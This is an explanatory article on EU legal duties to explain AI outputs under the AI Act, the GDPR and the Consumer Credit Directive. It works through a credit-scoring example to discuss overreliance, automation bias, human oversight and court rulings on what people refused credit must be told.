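# Explanation duties in AI law: how organisations can meet them, and whether explanations curb overreliance on AI

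## What counts as an explanation of an AI output, and what is overreliance?

Explanation duties are legal rules that require organisations to account for what their AI systems produce. In the European Union they come mainly from the AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data. Some of these duties serve employees who work with a system's outputs, and others serve the people the organisation makes decisions about. The duties are partly meant to help people notice when an output is wrong by showing them the reasons behind it. Experiments can test whether explanations do this, but the answer depends on how one defines "explanation" and "overreliance".

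Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company. For each loan application, the system produces a score that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. A loan officer reads the application and the score, then decides. In this case the score is low, the officer follows it, and the bank refuses the loan. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The bank is the deployer, because it uses the system in a professional capacity, and the applicant is the affected person. The officer is the reviewer, the human who sees the output and decides whether to follow it.

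These people want to know different things. The officer has to decide whether to follow this score, so he wants to know whether the system has misread something in the file or missed something he can see. The applicant wants to know what counted against her, whether the bank had its facts right, and what she could change before she applies again. She may also want to challenge the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) asks for explanations that let people understand, review and challenge automated decisions about them. An auditor wants to know how the system treats thousands of applicants, and whether it relies on anything it should not, such as gender.

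*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) distinguishes five audiences for explanations: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. XAI, or explainable AI, is the research field that builds explanation methods. These audiences' needs can conflict. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) note in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that auditors may demand formal, exhaustive documentation where an ordinary user needs something short.

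### What an explanation is

For the purposes of these duties, an explanation is information for a person about why an AI system produced a particular output, or about how it produces outputs in general. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US standards institute NIST, defines it similarly, as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. This definition is deliberately broad. An explanation can meet it without being correct or understood by anyone, which the paper treats as further requirements.

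Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 social science publications and defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question. These questions are contrastive: people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they don't name the alternative. "Why did you refuse me?" might mean "instead of lending me the money", "instead of offering me a smaller loan" or "when you lent to my brother", and each needs a different answer. Miller also found that people want one or two causes, not the full list, and that a good explainer chooses them based on what the listener already believes. One text therefore seems unlikely to serve the officer, the applicant and the auditor equally well.

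A simplified scoring rule helps to distinguish the kinds of explanation. Suppose every applicant starts with 600 points, gains 5 for each year in the current job and 1 for each €100 of monthly income, and loses 30 for each missed payment in the past two years. The bank lends at 620 points or more. The applicant has been in her job for two years (+10), earns €2,800 a month (+28) and has one missed payment on record (−30). Her score is 608, so the bank refuses her.

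The whole rule is a *global* explanation, because it covers how the system scores anybody. Her own sum is a *local* explanation, because it covers one output. The auditor mostly needs the global explanation, while the applicant and the officer mostly need the local one.

Local explanations come in several formats. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, like the +10, +28 and −30 above. SHAP is the best-known method for computing these numbers. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. For example, without the missed payment, she would have had 638 points and got the loan. An explanation by similar examples shows earlier applicants like her and how the system scored them or whether they repaid. Written reasons explain the output in words, such as "recent missed payment".

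Even this simple rule allows more than one true explanation of the same refusal. With an income of €4,000, the applicant would have reached exactly 620 points, so "you would have needed to earn €1,200 more" is as correct as "you would have needed a clean payment record". Somebody has to choose which explanation to give, and Martens and colleagues worry about who chooses and why. They give the example of a lender that tells a woman how much more she would need to earn while withholding the fact that the system would have approved her as a man.

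The toy rule is also unusual in that anyone can read it. Phillips and colleagues call such models self-interpretable, meaning that the model itself is the explanation and a reader can follow an application through it step by step. Decision trees and simple regression models are examples. Many modern systems can't be read this way. A model that combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees may predict well, but nobody can find the reason for a decision by reading through it. Separate software computes a *post hoc* explanation after the model has produced its output, often only by feeding the model chosen inputs and recording the results. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a bank would lose by insisting on a model it can read. Phillips and colleagues cite sources that assume a trade-off, but also the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who holds that in many cases there is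 none.

An explanation generated by separate software can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the system did. Martens and colleagues give the example of an unfaithful credit explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. An applicant could find that explanation sensible and spend two years in a job she dislikes without improving her chances of getting credit.

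An explanation can be faithful to how the system reached its output even when the output is wrong. Suppose the missed payment on the applicant's record belongs to another person with the same name. The attribution of −30 is still faithful, since the system did take off 30 points for a missed payment, but the score is wrong. Martens and colleagues separate two questions that people easily confuse: why the system denied someone credit, and why that person is not creditworthy. The first has a clear answer here, but the second has none, because on her real record the applicant is creditworthy by the bank's own rule. A sound score may also come with an explanation that has little to do with how the system reached it.

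### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Overreliance is accepting a wrong AI output, as the officer does if he follows the score that rests on a stranger's missed payment. Underreliance is rejecting a correct output. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

| | Officer follows the score | Officer overrides the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Score is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
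| **Score is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces this pair of errors to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called them misuse and disuse of automation. Martens and colleagues describe how disuse could happen in a bank. A credit officer gets SHAP values for twenty inputs and does not understand them. The officer already believes that only income matters, and ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending.

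Accepting a wrong output and rejecting a right one both lead to bad decisions, so a reviewer cannot become good just by being more suspicious. Suppose a bank's AI system scores 100 applications and gets 90 right. An officer who follows every score makes 90 right decisions and catches none of the 10 mistakes. A more wary colleague overrides 25 scores, including all 10 wrong ones but also 15 right ones. She ends with 85 right decisions, five fewer than the first officer, even though she never overrelied on the system.

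The officer who follows everything has a good record only because the system has one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, would deny that his reliance is appropriate, even on the 90 applications where it did no harm. The definition they favour, taken from Schemmer and colleagues, requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, whereas he merely complies. Researchers also differ over whether an officer overrelies if he had already decided to refuse an application before he saw a wrong score that supported refusal. On the broad definition he does, because he accepted a wrong output. A stricter definition counts this as overreliance only if the score changed his decision from right to wrong.

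Errors in a credit file are easier to establish than errors in a credit score. If an applicant's file lists a stranger's missed payment, anyone who checks the record can find the mistake. But a score is a forecast, and a bank that refuses an applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that for many decisions under human oversight, it will be difficult, perhaps impossible, to say what the correct outcome would have been. A bank may therefore be unable to identify overreliance in most of its files, even with a clear definition.

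Automation bias is the tendency to rely too readily on the output of an automated system, whereas overreliance is something a person does on a particular occasion. Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the AI Act mentions by name. They add that researchers had documented it well in settings such as aviation long before current AI. The EDPS cites work on aviation that describes how people tend to disregard contradictory information, or stop looking for it, once a computer has offered a solution, and how time pressure makes this worse. The loan officer with a queue of files and a score at the top of each is in a similar position.

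Some reviewers instead habitually reject a system's suggestions on principle. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), calls this aversion bias and discusses it alongside automation bias.

### Why trust is something else

Reliance on AI is different from trust in it, because reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) builds on Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers can ask people about their trust in a questionnaire, but to measure reliance they have to observe whether people act on the AI's advice.

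Trust and reliance often go together, but either can occur without the other. An officer may distrust the scoring system and follow it anyway because he has forty files to clear by evening. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons other than trust for relying on a system. The officer may also be afraid to override it. The EDPS observes that people hesitate to do so because of what could happen to them if the system later turns out to have been right. Conversely, an officer may trust the system and still override it whenever he knows the applicant's employer.

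Researchers have not always kept the words apart. Scharowski and colleagues compare two studies that both set out to measure trust. In one, Lai and Tan counted how often people went along with the machine's prediction. In the other, Cheng and colleagues handed out a survey. Two such studies can reach opposite conclusions about whether explanations "increase trust" without contradicting each other at all. (Some philosophers would drop the word for machines entirely, on the grounds that an object cannot betray anyone, so that people can only ever rely on it.)

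A bank learns almost nothing about whether its officers would catch a wrong score from a staff survey in which they report high trust in the scoring system. More trust is not obviously good, since it helps when the score is right but hurts when it is wrong.

### Informing, checking and persuading

Martens and colleagues list at least five purposes that an AI explanation can have. Two of them can conflict: increasing acceptance of the system, and revealing erroneous reasoning so that somebody can correct it. An explanation can serve both when the score is right, but one that makes the officer more comfortable with a wrong score makes him less likely to stop and correct it.

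Explanation formats differ in how much they help the loan officer discover that the missed payment on the applicant's record is a stranger's. "You would have needed to earn €1,200 more" is true and gives the applicant a target, but it gives the officer no reason to check the payment record, where the mistake lies. The attribution of −30 for a missed payment points to the right place, and an officer with time to spare might call her to ask about it. The written reason, "A recent missed payment indicates an elevated risk of default," is also faithful, but it is what an experienced loan officer would say himself, so he may well accept it without checking the record.

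An explanation can inform an applicant, help a reviewer catch an error, or merely persuade, and doing one of these well is poor evidence that it does another. The EDPS lists as a flawed assumption the belief that transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight, and warns that a coherent explanation can make a flawed model seem legitimate. For example, a bank could send refusal letters that every applicant understands while its officers keep approving the AI's mistaken refusals.

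## What does the EU AI Act require for the people who use and oversee AI systems?

The loan officer can catch a wrong score only if he understands what it means, has the authority to reject it and has enough time to check the file. Three articles of the AI Act bear on these conditions. Under Article 13, the software company must make its system understandable to the bank. Under Article 14, it must design the system so that a person can oversee it. Under Article 26, the bank must assign suitable people to oversee it. These articles place no duties on the officer. The applicant's right to an explanation comes from Article 86 and the GDPR.

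The three articles cover only high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, gives the example of credit scoring that denies people a loan. AI in regulated products such as medical devices can also be high-risk, under Annex I. A provider may classify an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, unless it profiles people, as credit scoring does.

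### What the software company owes the bank

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The company must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the bank can expect and the known circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover the input data the system needs and how well it performs for particular groups of people. For example, if the system uses payment records matched by name, the company should warn the bank that a record may belong to a different person.

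Two points in the list directly concern explanation. Article 13(3)(b)(iv) covers the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A company whose system displays SHAP values beside each score would describe that feature here. Article 13(3)(b)(vii) covers information that enables the bank to interpret the output. For the applicant's score of 608, this might include how many past applicants with similar scores repaid their loans, and whether the 12-point gap between her score and the threshold is large enough to be meaningful.

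Both points apply only "where applicable". Read literally, point (iv) requires the company to describe any explanation feature the system has, but not to build one. The general requirement in Article 13(1) has no such qualifier, however. If the bank cannot interpret a score without knowing what influenced it, the company has to provide that information. The Act does not specify a format or set a test of whether the explanations are faithful to how the system works.

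Article 14 concerns the design of the system, including its interface. The company can build oversight measures into the software, such as a screen that shows the payment record beside the score. It can also specify measures for the bank to carry out, such as a second look at every refusal within 20 points of the threshold. Article 14(4) then lists what the system must enable the officer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

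- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The duty on automation bias is in Article 14(4)(b), which singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier trace it to the Commission's first draft of April 2021. The European Parliament described the problem more fully in an opinion, which cited experiments and warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement. The final Act doesn't include this description, and it names automation bias without explaining what causes it.

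### What the bank has to do

Article 26(2) requires the bank to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An officer lacks competence if he has never learned what the score predicts, and arguably lacks authority if he needs his manager's signature to override a score but not to follow it. Support could include enough time for each file, but the Act sets no minimum. Article 26(3) also leaves the bank free to organise its staff and resources.

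The bank must also follow the company's instructions and monitor the system in use. Banks can satisfy the general monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in EU financial law. If a bank has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when officers use it as instructed, the bank must stop using it and inform the company and the authorities.

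Where the bank controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. That wording fits a large set of applications better than one applicant's file. The stranger's missed payment on the applicant's record falls more clearly under the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate.

Under Article 25, a bank can also become a provider itself if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or takes a tool that was not high-risk and uses it to score credit. It then takes on the provider's duties under Articles 13 and 14. In that case, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, requires the original provider to share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the bank targeted access for testing. The original provider does not have to do any of this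 if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

### The softened duty on AI literacy

Article 4, on AI literacy, is broader because it covers providers and deployers of all AI systems, high-risk or not. It has applied since 2 February 2025. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. Organisations originally had to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and are explicitly not required to guarantee any specific level for any individual.

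EU lawmakers justified the change by citing the burden on companies, especially smaller ones. They also required the Commission and the Member States to help, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

The change matters less for the loan officer than it might seem, because lawmakers left Article 26 unchanged for high-risk systems. A general course on AI may satisfy Article 4 even if he learns little from it, but it probably would not satisfy Article 26(2) if he still can't interpret a score afterwards.

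### When the duties start to apply

Articles 13, 14 and 26 were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 Regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed them. According to its recitals, this was mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise compliance were late.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Article 4 on AI literacy, softened since 27 July 2026 |
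| 2 December 2027 | Articles 13, 14 and 26 for Annex III systems, such as credit scoring and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for Annex I systems, such as AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

If the company put its scoring system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once the design changes significantly after that date. The relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on the market or into service. For example, the company might sell the system to another bank in early 2027, and this bank might buy the same version in 2029. As long as the design stays the same, neither the company nor this bank has to comply with Articles 13, 14 and 26 for that system.

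Lenders often retrain credit-scoring models as the economy and their customers change. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. It is unclear whether routine retraining would qualify, so a bank that relies on the exemption needs to know what its supplier changes in each update.

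### Standards and guidelines

Articles 13 and 14 use words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriate", which harmonised standards are supposed to translate into technical specifications. The standards are voluntary, but if a company follows them, its system is presumed to comply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because the authorities have to show that the system does not comply. The presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed a standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

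In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to develop the standards, including those on transparency and human oversight. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, while the rest were still in development.

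The German standards institute, DIN, published a draft on human oversight in August 2026 as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with a public consultation until 7 October. DIN says the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it is more obviously aimed at the bank's supplier than at the bank. A companion draft on transparency, which StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page summarises, has the same main audience.

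The Commission's guidelines are also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, use examples to help organisations work out whether a system is high-risk, but do not cover what the Act then requires. In the general part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the Commission promises further guidelines on the requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers. It also notes that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

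The 2026 amendments require the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26 but set no fixed date for them. A bank preparing for December 2027 therefore has to start mostly from the wording of the articles.

### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

A software company might try to comply with Article 14(4)(b) by adding a page about automation bias to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as mere notification. The text requires the company to enable reviewers to remain aware of the bias, but does not expressly require the company to reduce it. A reviewer who knows about automation bias can still follow a wrong score when busy. A lighter workload might help more, but it falls outside the literal wording because it would not make the reviewer more aware of the bias.

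They favour a stricter reading. Because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, they think that providers must take measures that reduce automation bias and that somebody has to assess whether warnings work. But they accept that the wording may be cautious because researchers are still unsure what causes this bias in high-risk uses and what would remedy it.

The Act also does not address underreliance. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this may reflect a choice to protect human autonomy, even if people make some mistakes as a result. A company could then guard against overreliance by designing a screen that nudges officers towards overriding the score. This would harm the bank and its applicants, because officers would approve loans that the system had rightly advised against and turn away applicants whose high scores were correct.

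The Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties, although many of its causes lie with the deployer. The company that provides the system controls the interface and the instructions, but the bank that uses it decides how many files an officer handles, how it trains him and what happens if he gets a decision wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26(2) should be read together with Article 14, which would require the bank to make its officers aware of automation bias as far as it controls the causes. They call this reading plausible, and courts will have few chances to test it before the articles apply.

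A large company that violates its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But breaches will be hard to prove, because awareness is a state of mind. Evidence that officers overrelied on the system could show that the measures failed, but one wrong refusal is weak evidence, because the officer could have made the mistake for another reason. Showing a bias usually requires data on many decisions, and re-creating the bank's working conditions in an experiment afterwards would probably cost too much.

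Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to depend on expert witnesses who examine the conditions of oversight, including the time stamps on decisions. If the logs show that an officer approved sixty refusals in ten minutes, an expert could reasonably doubt that he read the files. A less extreme record would be harder to interpret, since experienced officers decide easy cases quickly.

Disputes about fairness make it even harder to say which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from Langer and colleagues. The provider of a recruitment system promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which misses the provider's 80% threshold, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The employer may decide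 that the process was fair, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed percentage. It is therefore unclear whether a reviewer who accepts this result has overrelied on the system.

Automation bias can also matter for Annex III systems that are exempt from the high-risk rules because they are not meant to replace or influence a human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer even to a system that is only supposed to support them, and that providers judge for themselves whether the exemption applies. This gap doesn't affect credit scoring, because Annex III systems that profile people always count as high-risk, but it could affect other tools.

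They propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers, and ideally deployers, have to keep up with it. The "gold standard" might be to test each oversight arrangement empirically, but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would require such expensive testing for every high-risk system. As an alternative, they suggest a checklist of the causes of automation bias and remedies for it, verified by psychologists.

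### Could oversight rules make matters worse?

Ben Green raises a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After surveying 41 policies that prescribe human oversight, he argues that people are largely unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies also do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can justify adopting a questionable algorithm because a human has the final say, and when something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame that human. In the loan case, the bank could answer a complaint about a badly designed score by saying that an officer had approved the refusal.

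Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it through a democratic process. Public review suits a government agency better than a private bank, but both could be required to provide evidence.

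This objection applies less to the AI Act than to a law that relies on oversight alone. Providers must also meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and risk management, and under Article 14 oversight is meant particularly to guard against the risks that remain after those measures. But the provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance, and no outside body checks it before sale. If that assessment is poor, the officer is again the main protection against a bad score.

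Most of those who want to strengthen oversight accept that reviewers are unreliable but think they can become more reliable. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will fail, much as democracies limit the power of their officeholders. In a bank, this might mean that two officers decide difficult cases together, or that reviewers rotate. According to Sterz and colleagues in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an effective overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, self-control and the right intentions. An officer who has forty files to clear and cannot see the underlying payment records lacks some of these, and the bank could provide them.

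The two sides disagree mainly about whether better working conditions would make reviewers good enough at catching errors, which is an empirical question. They would also treat missing evidence differently. Green's proposal would bar an institution from adopting the system unless it could show that its oversight worked. The AI Act requires the bank to appoint competent officers and support them, but does not expressly require it to find out how many wrong scores they catch.

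## What must a person affected by an AI-supported decision be told?

When the bank refuses the applicant, she learns the outcome but not her score of 608, the threshold of 620 or the missed payment that lowered her score by 30 points. Three EU laws may entitle her to more information. They differ mainly in how much the decision must depend on the AI system before she can ask for it.

| Law | When she can ask | What she can have explained | Start date |
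|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The decision rests "solely" on automated processing | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The credit assessment involves automated processing | The assessment, including its logic and risks | 20 November 2026, through national law |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The bank decides on the basis of a high-risk system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear: August 2026 or December 2027 |

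### When does a score count as a decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), she can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide this information even if nobody asks.

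Adding a human does not always change the legal position, although the word "solely" seems to exclude the loan case, where an officer makes the final decision. The human must have the training and authority to depart from the system's proposal, as Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) note in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry. On a widespread view, however, Article 22 did not apply if a human really examined each case, even if that human was prone to automation bias.

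In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to banks. A bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told the applicant their score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the banks, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

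The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans almost every time. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the agency would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because the bank had not calculated it.

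The loan case is slightly different because the bank runs the scoring software itself, but similar reasoning could apply. If officers almost never depart from a low score, the score effectively determines the outcome, and the applicant has a good argument that Article 22 covers her refusal. If they often override scores after examining the file, the bank can argue that humans make the decisions. Her right to an explanation under the GDPR may therefore depend on how heavily the officers rely on the system. The Court did not specify what percentage of decisions must follow the score, and the applicant can't see the bank's override statistics.

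### What the explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the EU clarified what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough.

Austria's data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more, and lost in October 2019. D&B had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, nevertheless decided that D&B had done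 enough. CK then took the city to court.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to disclose. According to the expert, D&B had to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted D&B to provide a list of the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

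The Court of Justice did not adopt this list, but held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But an organisation can't refuse to explain a system on the grounds that it is complicated. The person must be able to understand which of her personal data the system used.

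The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation. In the loan case, "you would have needed to earn €1,200 more" is such an explanation, but it does not reveal that the system used the applicant's payment record. The bank would probably be safer listing the data used and then describing the changes that would have made a difference.

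The words "actually applied" seem to make faithfulness a legal requirement. Even a clear explanation fails if it cites a factor the model does not use. In CK's case, the Court held that D&B had to explain how it reached the result used to refuse her. D&B also had to explain any difference between that result and the one it had sent her.

A person can check whether the data are correct by using a different part of Article 15(1), the general right of access to her personal data. This may help the loan applicant more than the explanation does. She might learn from the explanation that a missed payment counted against her, then find that the underlying record lists a lender she has never dealt with. She can then demand that the bank correct the record.

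### Who decides what stays secret?

Austrian law generally ruled out access where it would compromise a trade secret of the organisation or a third party. The Court held that this rule conflicts with the GDPR, which requires balancing the competing interests in each case. An organisation that considers information protected must give it to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the person receives. Secrecy may limit disclosure but must not lead to a refusal of all information. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

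Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, its secrecy gives it commercial value, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. It is well known that missed payments lower a credit score, but the number of points a particular lender deducts might be secret. The bank could therefore usually name the main factors without revealing their weights.

In the loan case, the bank has the duty to explain, but the secret would probably belong to the software supplier. If a court asks for details that only the supplier has, the bank needs the supplier's cooperation. Proceedings can also be slow. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after D&B had lost in Austria, and the dispute then returned to Vienna.

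### A broader right for borrowers, and a possible change to the GDPR

The applicant may not need to prove that the score decided her case. Under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, she can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation if the creditworthiness assessment involved automated processing of personal data. The directive does not require the assessment to be solely automated, so the officer's review does not remove the right. Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II* explains that she can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. The lender must inform her of these rights. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), Member States had to apply the new rules from 20 November 2026.

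The directive also limits what lenders may consider, so borrowers can check the explanation against those limits. Wendehorst and Dorffner note that the assessment must rest on relevant and accurate information, such as income and expenses. Lenders must verify this information appropriately and may not use social networks or especially sensitive data, such as health data. An explanation that mentions the applicant's social media activity would reveal a breach. Mortgages come under separate rules, so a home buyer may have to rely on the GDPR or the AI Act instead.

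The GDPR right could still change, because the European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a wider revision of EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objects that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the Member States, appeared to drop this change.

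The Member States agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported that negotiations with the other EU institutions would follow (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Articles 15 and 22 therefore remain in force, unchanged since the Court interpreted them.

### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

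The European Parliament added Article 86 to the AI Act late in the legislative process. Wendehorst and Dorffner describe it as the Act's only individual right in the strict sense. They also trace it, at least indirectly, to wording from an earlier opinion by Wendehorst, so when they argue for reading it broadly, they are partly defending her proposal.

Under Article 86, an affected person can ask the deployer to explain a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the condition depends on her own view of the harm, a loan applicant does not first have to prove that the bank violated a right. Wendehorst and Dorffner report that most scholars limit Article 86 to unfavourable decisions. On that reading, an applicant who gets the loan could not use it to find out why.

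**The system.** The right in Article 86 covers the high-risk uses in Annex III, except safety components of critical infrastructure. Scholars disagree about whether it also covers Annex III systems that are exempt from the high-risk rules because they pose no significant risk. Most think it does not. Wendehorst and Dorffner agree if the provider's system is exempt from the start, but they argue that a deployer using a high-risk system can't avoid the duty to explain by claiming that it used the system only for a minor task.

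The right to an explanation applies only if the bank decided "on the basis of" the output. A recital narrows this to decisions based "mainly" on the output, which could exclude cases where an officer gave the score limited weight. Wendehorst and Dorffner favour a broader reading that covers any use of the output that could materially influence the decision. They reason that lawmakers must have meant to add something to Article 22 of the GDPR, although they accept that the SCHUFA judgment removed much of the need for a separate right. Their reading would protect the loan applicant better, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "mainly" in the recital.

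The bank must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It could tell the applicant: "Our system gave you 608 points, and we normally lend from 620. A loan officer reviewed your application and followed the score. The main factor against you was a missed payment in the past two years." If the officer had also doubted that the applicant's job was secure, and this doubt was a main element of the decision, the bank would have to include it. SHAP values for the score would not show the doubt, because they explain the system's output and not the officer's assessment.

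**Exceptions and other laws.** EU law, or national law that complies with it, can restrict the Article 86 right to an explanation. Article 86 also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) concludes in a footnote that Article 86 does not apply when the GDPR explanation does. The new credit rules may limit its role further for consumer loans. Article 86 could matter more to a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who looked at an AI ranking, because the recruiter's genuine review may rule out Article 22 of the GDPR.

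People can use Article 86 only if they know that AI was involved. Article 26(11) of the AI Act therefore requires deployers to inform people when they use an Annex III high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. This duty is broader than the one in Article 86 because it applies even if the decision has no serious effect. Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest that if a deployer stays silent, objective signs of AI use could oblige it to explain how it reached its decision. One such sign might be that most companies in the sector use AI for similar decisions.

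They also discuss compensation for a missing explanation. The harm would mainly be that the person had a worse chance of challenging the decision, and it may be hard to put a monetary value on that.

### Has Article 86 started to apply?

Read on its own, Article 86 already applies. The European Union's 2026 amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, but they did not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the Commission's online version of the provision, shows no amendment, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) doesn't discuss Article 86, but it warns organisations not to assume that every provision was postponed and to check the date of each one.

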